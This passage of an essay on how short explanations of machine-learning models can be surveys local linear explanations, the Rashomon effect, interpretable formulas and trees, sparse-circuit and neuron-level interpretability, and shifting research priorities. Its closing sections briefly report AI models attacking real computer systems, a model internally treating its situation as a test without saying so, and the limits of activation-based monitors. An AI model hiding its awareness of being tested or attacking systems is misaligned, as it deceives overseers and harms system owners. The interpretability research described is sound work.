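An explanation of one neighbourhood is shorter only because the neighbourhood is small. About 9.8 million cubes of side 0.2 fill the input space, and explaining each one takes 1,024 bits, so explaining all of them takes the same 10 billion bits.

A limit on the model's curvature helps much more. If the slope of f changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the linear function that matches the value and slope of f at x0 differs from f by at most r²/2 within distance r. For a model with ten inputs and an output between 0 and 1, about 100 bits can store the value and the ten slopes precisely enough to keep the error below 0.05 up to a radius of 0.3, compared with a radius of 0.05 for a constant explanation. In ten dimensions, a ball six times as wide has about 60 million times the volume. Rao cites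 Theorem 3.15 as a justification for LIME, a method that typically fits a linear model around one input, but limited curvature would be a better justification.

### Another model for the same task

A bank can also use a simpler model instead of explaining f. The counting bound rules out short copies of most functions, but a short rule may still predict defaults as well as f does, even if it disagrees with f about many applicants. If each model is wrong about 20% of applicants, the two may disagree on as many as 40%.

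Many different models can be almost equally accurate. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Cynthia Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their co-authors use it to argue that simple models are often accurate enough. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) starts from the observation that many standard algorithms perform about equally well on a vast number of data sets, and sets out conditions under which one of the accurate models must be simple.

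Call a model good if its error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error in some complex class. Suppose the good models include a ball, meaning one model and everything in the complex class within distance δ of it. Suppose also that the complex class contains a simpler class that covers it with error δ, meaning that every model in the complex class is within δ of some model in the simpler one. Then the simple model nearest the centre of the ball lies inside the ball, so it is good. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) illustrates a set of good models with room for four balls that do not overlap, and so at least four different simple models.

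Descriptions of 300 bits cannot cover the class of all yes/no functions of twenty features unless we allow errors close to 50%. We therefore have to restrict the complex class before a simple class can cover it.

Noise makes the other condition, a large set of good models, more likely. If a random quarter of the recorded outcomes are wrong, every gap in accuracy between two models is halved, so a difference of 4 percentage points becomes 2. More models then fall within any fixed margin of the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) adds that analysts respond to noise by choosing simpler classes, in which a larger share of models is good. It also proves that adding noise to the features increases this share for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights.

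Jaakkola and colleagues calculated in their 2023 paper that if all probability distributions over the features and the outcome are equally likely, noise makes even the best possible rule wrong in 25% of cases on average. But this calculation also gives every possibility equal weight, and real data sets are not typical of all distributions, just as trained models are not typical of all functions.

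#### Short formulas on real data

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, tested short formulas on twelve data sets. They split each numerical feature at its median and selected up to ten features. For each combination of values, the formula gave the answer that was correct at least half the time in the training data. They preferred a formula with fewer features if it came within one percentage point of the best. They compared these formulas with random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees.

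| Data set | Short formulas | Random forests | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 95.9% | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Hepatitis | 80.7% | 78.2% | 79.0% |
| Colon | 80.6% | 83.9% | 72.6% |

One of the breast cancer formulas predicts a benign tumour if a measure of cell size is low, or if measures of bare nuclei and bland chromatin are both low. It was right in 94.1% of test cases. With twenty features to choose from, a formula of this size would take about 25 bits.

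The usual formula for the Colon data, "p1 or p2", is even simpler. Here p1 and p2 are yes/no features, each related to a gene. Choosing the two from 5,997 candidates takes about 24 bits. The data set has fewer than 100 cases, so the gap between the formulas and the random forest is at most three cases.

In *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024) also obtained accuracies similar to those of random forests and XGBoost on seven data sets, using short formulas. Their method derives the conditions in these formulas from the numerical features.

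These results do not make the formulas good explanations of the larger models. On the breast cancer data, the error rates imply that the formulas and the random forests disagree on at most 6.7% of cases. On the hepatitis data, they could disagree on up to 41%, even though the formulas are slightly more accurate. The formula could badly mislead a doctor who wants to know why the forest gave a particular answer, but it is useful if the hospital uses it in place of the forest.

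Simple models also fall short on some tasks. On a road safety data set, one formula with five features was right in 73.2% of cases, while the larger models averaged 83.2%, so the formula made about 60% more errors. The formula is one of 2^32 functions of its five features, so it takes at most 32 bits to describe, not counting the names of the features. A 300-bit budget allows a longer formula, but longer formulas can fit chance patterns in the training data. For photographs and ordinary text, there may be no simple class that comes close to the complex one, and then the Rashomon argument gives no guarantee.

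### Concepts built from simple questions

The savings so far depend on the allowed error. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) describe a case where this dependence disappears. They consider a yes/no function, which they call a concept, and decision trees whose questions all come from a fixed class. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions on any path to a final answer.

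The class of questions has to be simple, meaning that its VC dimension is bounded. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the questions can divide in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can divide three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot divide any four points in all sixteen.

Bressan and colleagues prove that exactly one of three things is then true:

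- For some data distribution, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the concept.
- Trees get arbitrarily close under every distribution, but no guarantee on their depth depends on the error alone.
- Some constant depth is enough for every distribution and every error, however small.

If even a very weak guarantee holds, such as a depth of 2^(1/ε) for error ε under every distribution, then a constant depth is also enough. There is therefore no intermediate case in which the required depth grows steadily as the error shrinks.

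A disc in the plane illustrates all three cases. If the questions may use only vertical lines, no tree can tell a point inside the disc from a point outside it that is directly above. If they may use any line, trees can approximate the disc under every distribution, but Bressan and colleagues expect the number of lines to grow as the data crowd closer to the edge. If no data ever fall in a narrow ring just outside the disc, a polygon that runs through the ring can separate the data inside the disc from the data outside it perfectly. For a disc of radius 1, eight lines are enough if the ring has width 0.1, and 23 are needed if it has width 0.01.

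This theorem is compatible with the counting bound because the constant depends on the concept and can be enormous. With twenty yes/no features and one feature per question, a tree of depth 20 can compute every function exactly, so all 2^1,048,576 functions belong to the third case. But a tree of that depth can contain 1,048,575 questions, and almost all of these functions still need about a million bits to describe.

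Bressan and colleagues also show that a constant depth is enough if and only if the concept can be built exactly, using "and", "or" and "not", from finitely many of the base questions or from sets that single questions can approximate arbitrarily well. The explanation has a fixed depth because the concept already had that structure. The theorem does not show how to find the tree, or whether a trained network has computed such a concept.

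### One behaviour at a time

For a large network, the most promising restriction may be to explain a single behaviour, as Sharkey suggested for auditing deception. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), using networks they had designed for the purpose. They trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

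They then wrote twenty tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it. A circuit consists of nodes, which are neurons or individual channels that carry information between parts of the network, and edges, which are nonzero weights. The pruning method learns which nodes it can switch off by fixing them at their average values. It penalises mistakes and the number of remaining nodes, and the team stopped pruning at a set level of performance.

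The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the point where the string has to end. In a network with a million nonzero weights, it takes about 180 bits to identify the nine that form the circuit's edges. Storing their values and a constant for each node, at 16 bits per number, brings the total to about 500 bits.

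The rule "close the string with the mark that opened it" describes the same behaviour in far fewer bits, but a circuit can also show when the network will fail. One model determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the complete network did fail on long nested lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also make it fail.

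Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full network severely hurt the network's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same general performance. But each circuit explains only its own task. The main components of the string circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. The remaining edges may matter on other text.

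Sparsity also makes models less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights can be more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the researchers do not expect to train leading models this way. They also warn that leading models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

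One way around this problem is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In early tests, the researchers changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with the other type of quotation mark. They suggest training such sparse models only on important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.

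#### Neurons in ordinary models

Later work suggests that ordinary models may need less untangling than this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposed that most neurons in large language models have one main job. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and estimated that about 90% of these outputs had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

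His colleagues tested short descriptions more directly in a related model. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron studied, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. For strong activations, simulating a neuron from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

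In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers this work important but thinks some reactions to it went too far. He points out that the new 90% figure is not directly comparable to an earlier project's finding that only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

Short descriptions of the parts also do not add up to a short description of the whole. If a model had a million neurons and each needed ten words, the descriptions would come to about 55 million bits, or 55 long novels, and would still not cover how the neurons work together. An auditor who needs to understand only a few hundred neurons could read their descriptions in less than an hour.

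#### A change of priorities

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and seven co-authors (December 2025) describe how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

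Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account has proved difficult, but he does not claim it is impossible. His reasons for explaining less than the whole model are mostly practical. Newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic also has to investigate specific incidents, including some in which its models attacked real computer systems. For these, investigators need to know what the model was representing internally when it acted, which is a much smaller question than how the whole network works.

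One tool for this describes a single internal state. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation, the list of numbers at one point in a network's computation, into text, and a second to reconstruct the activation from that text. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 65,000 bits, while 100 words of English carry about 550, so the text cannot preserve every possible activation. The descriptions still revealed cases, during an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings with other methods. Anthropic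 now uses monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
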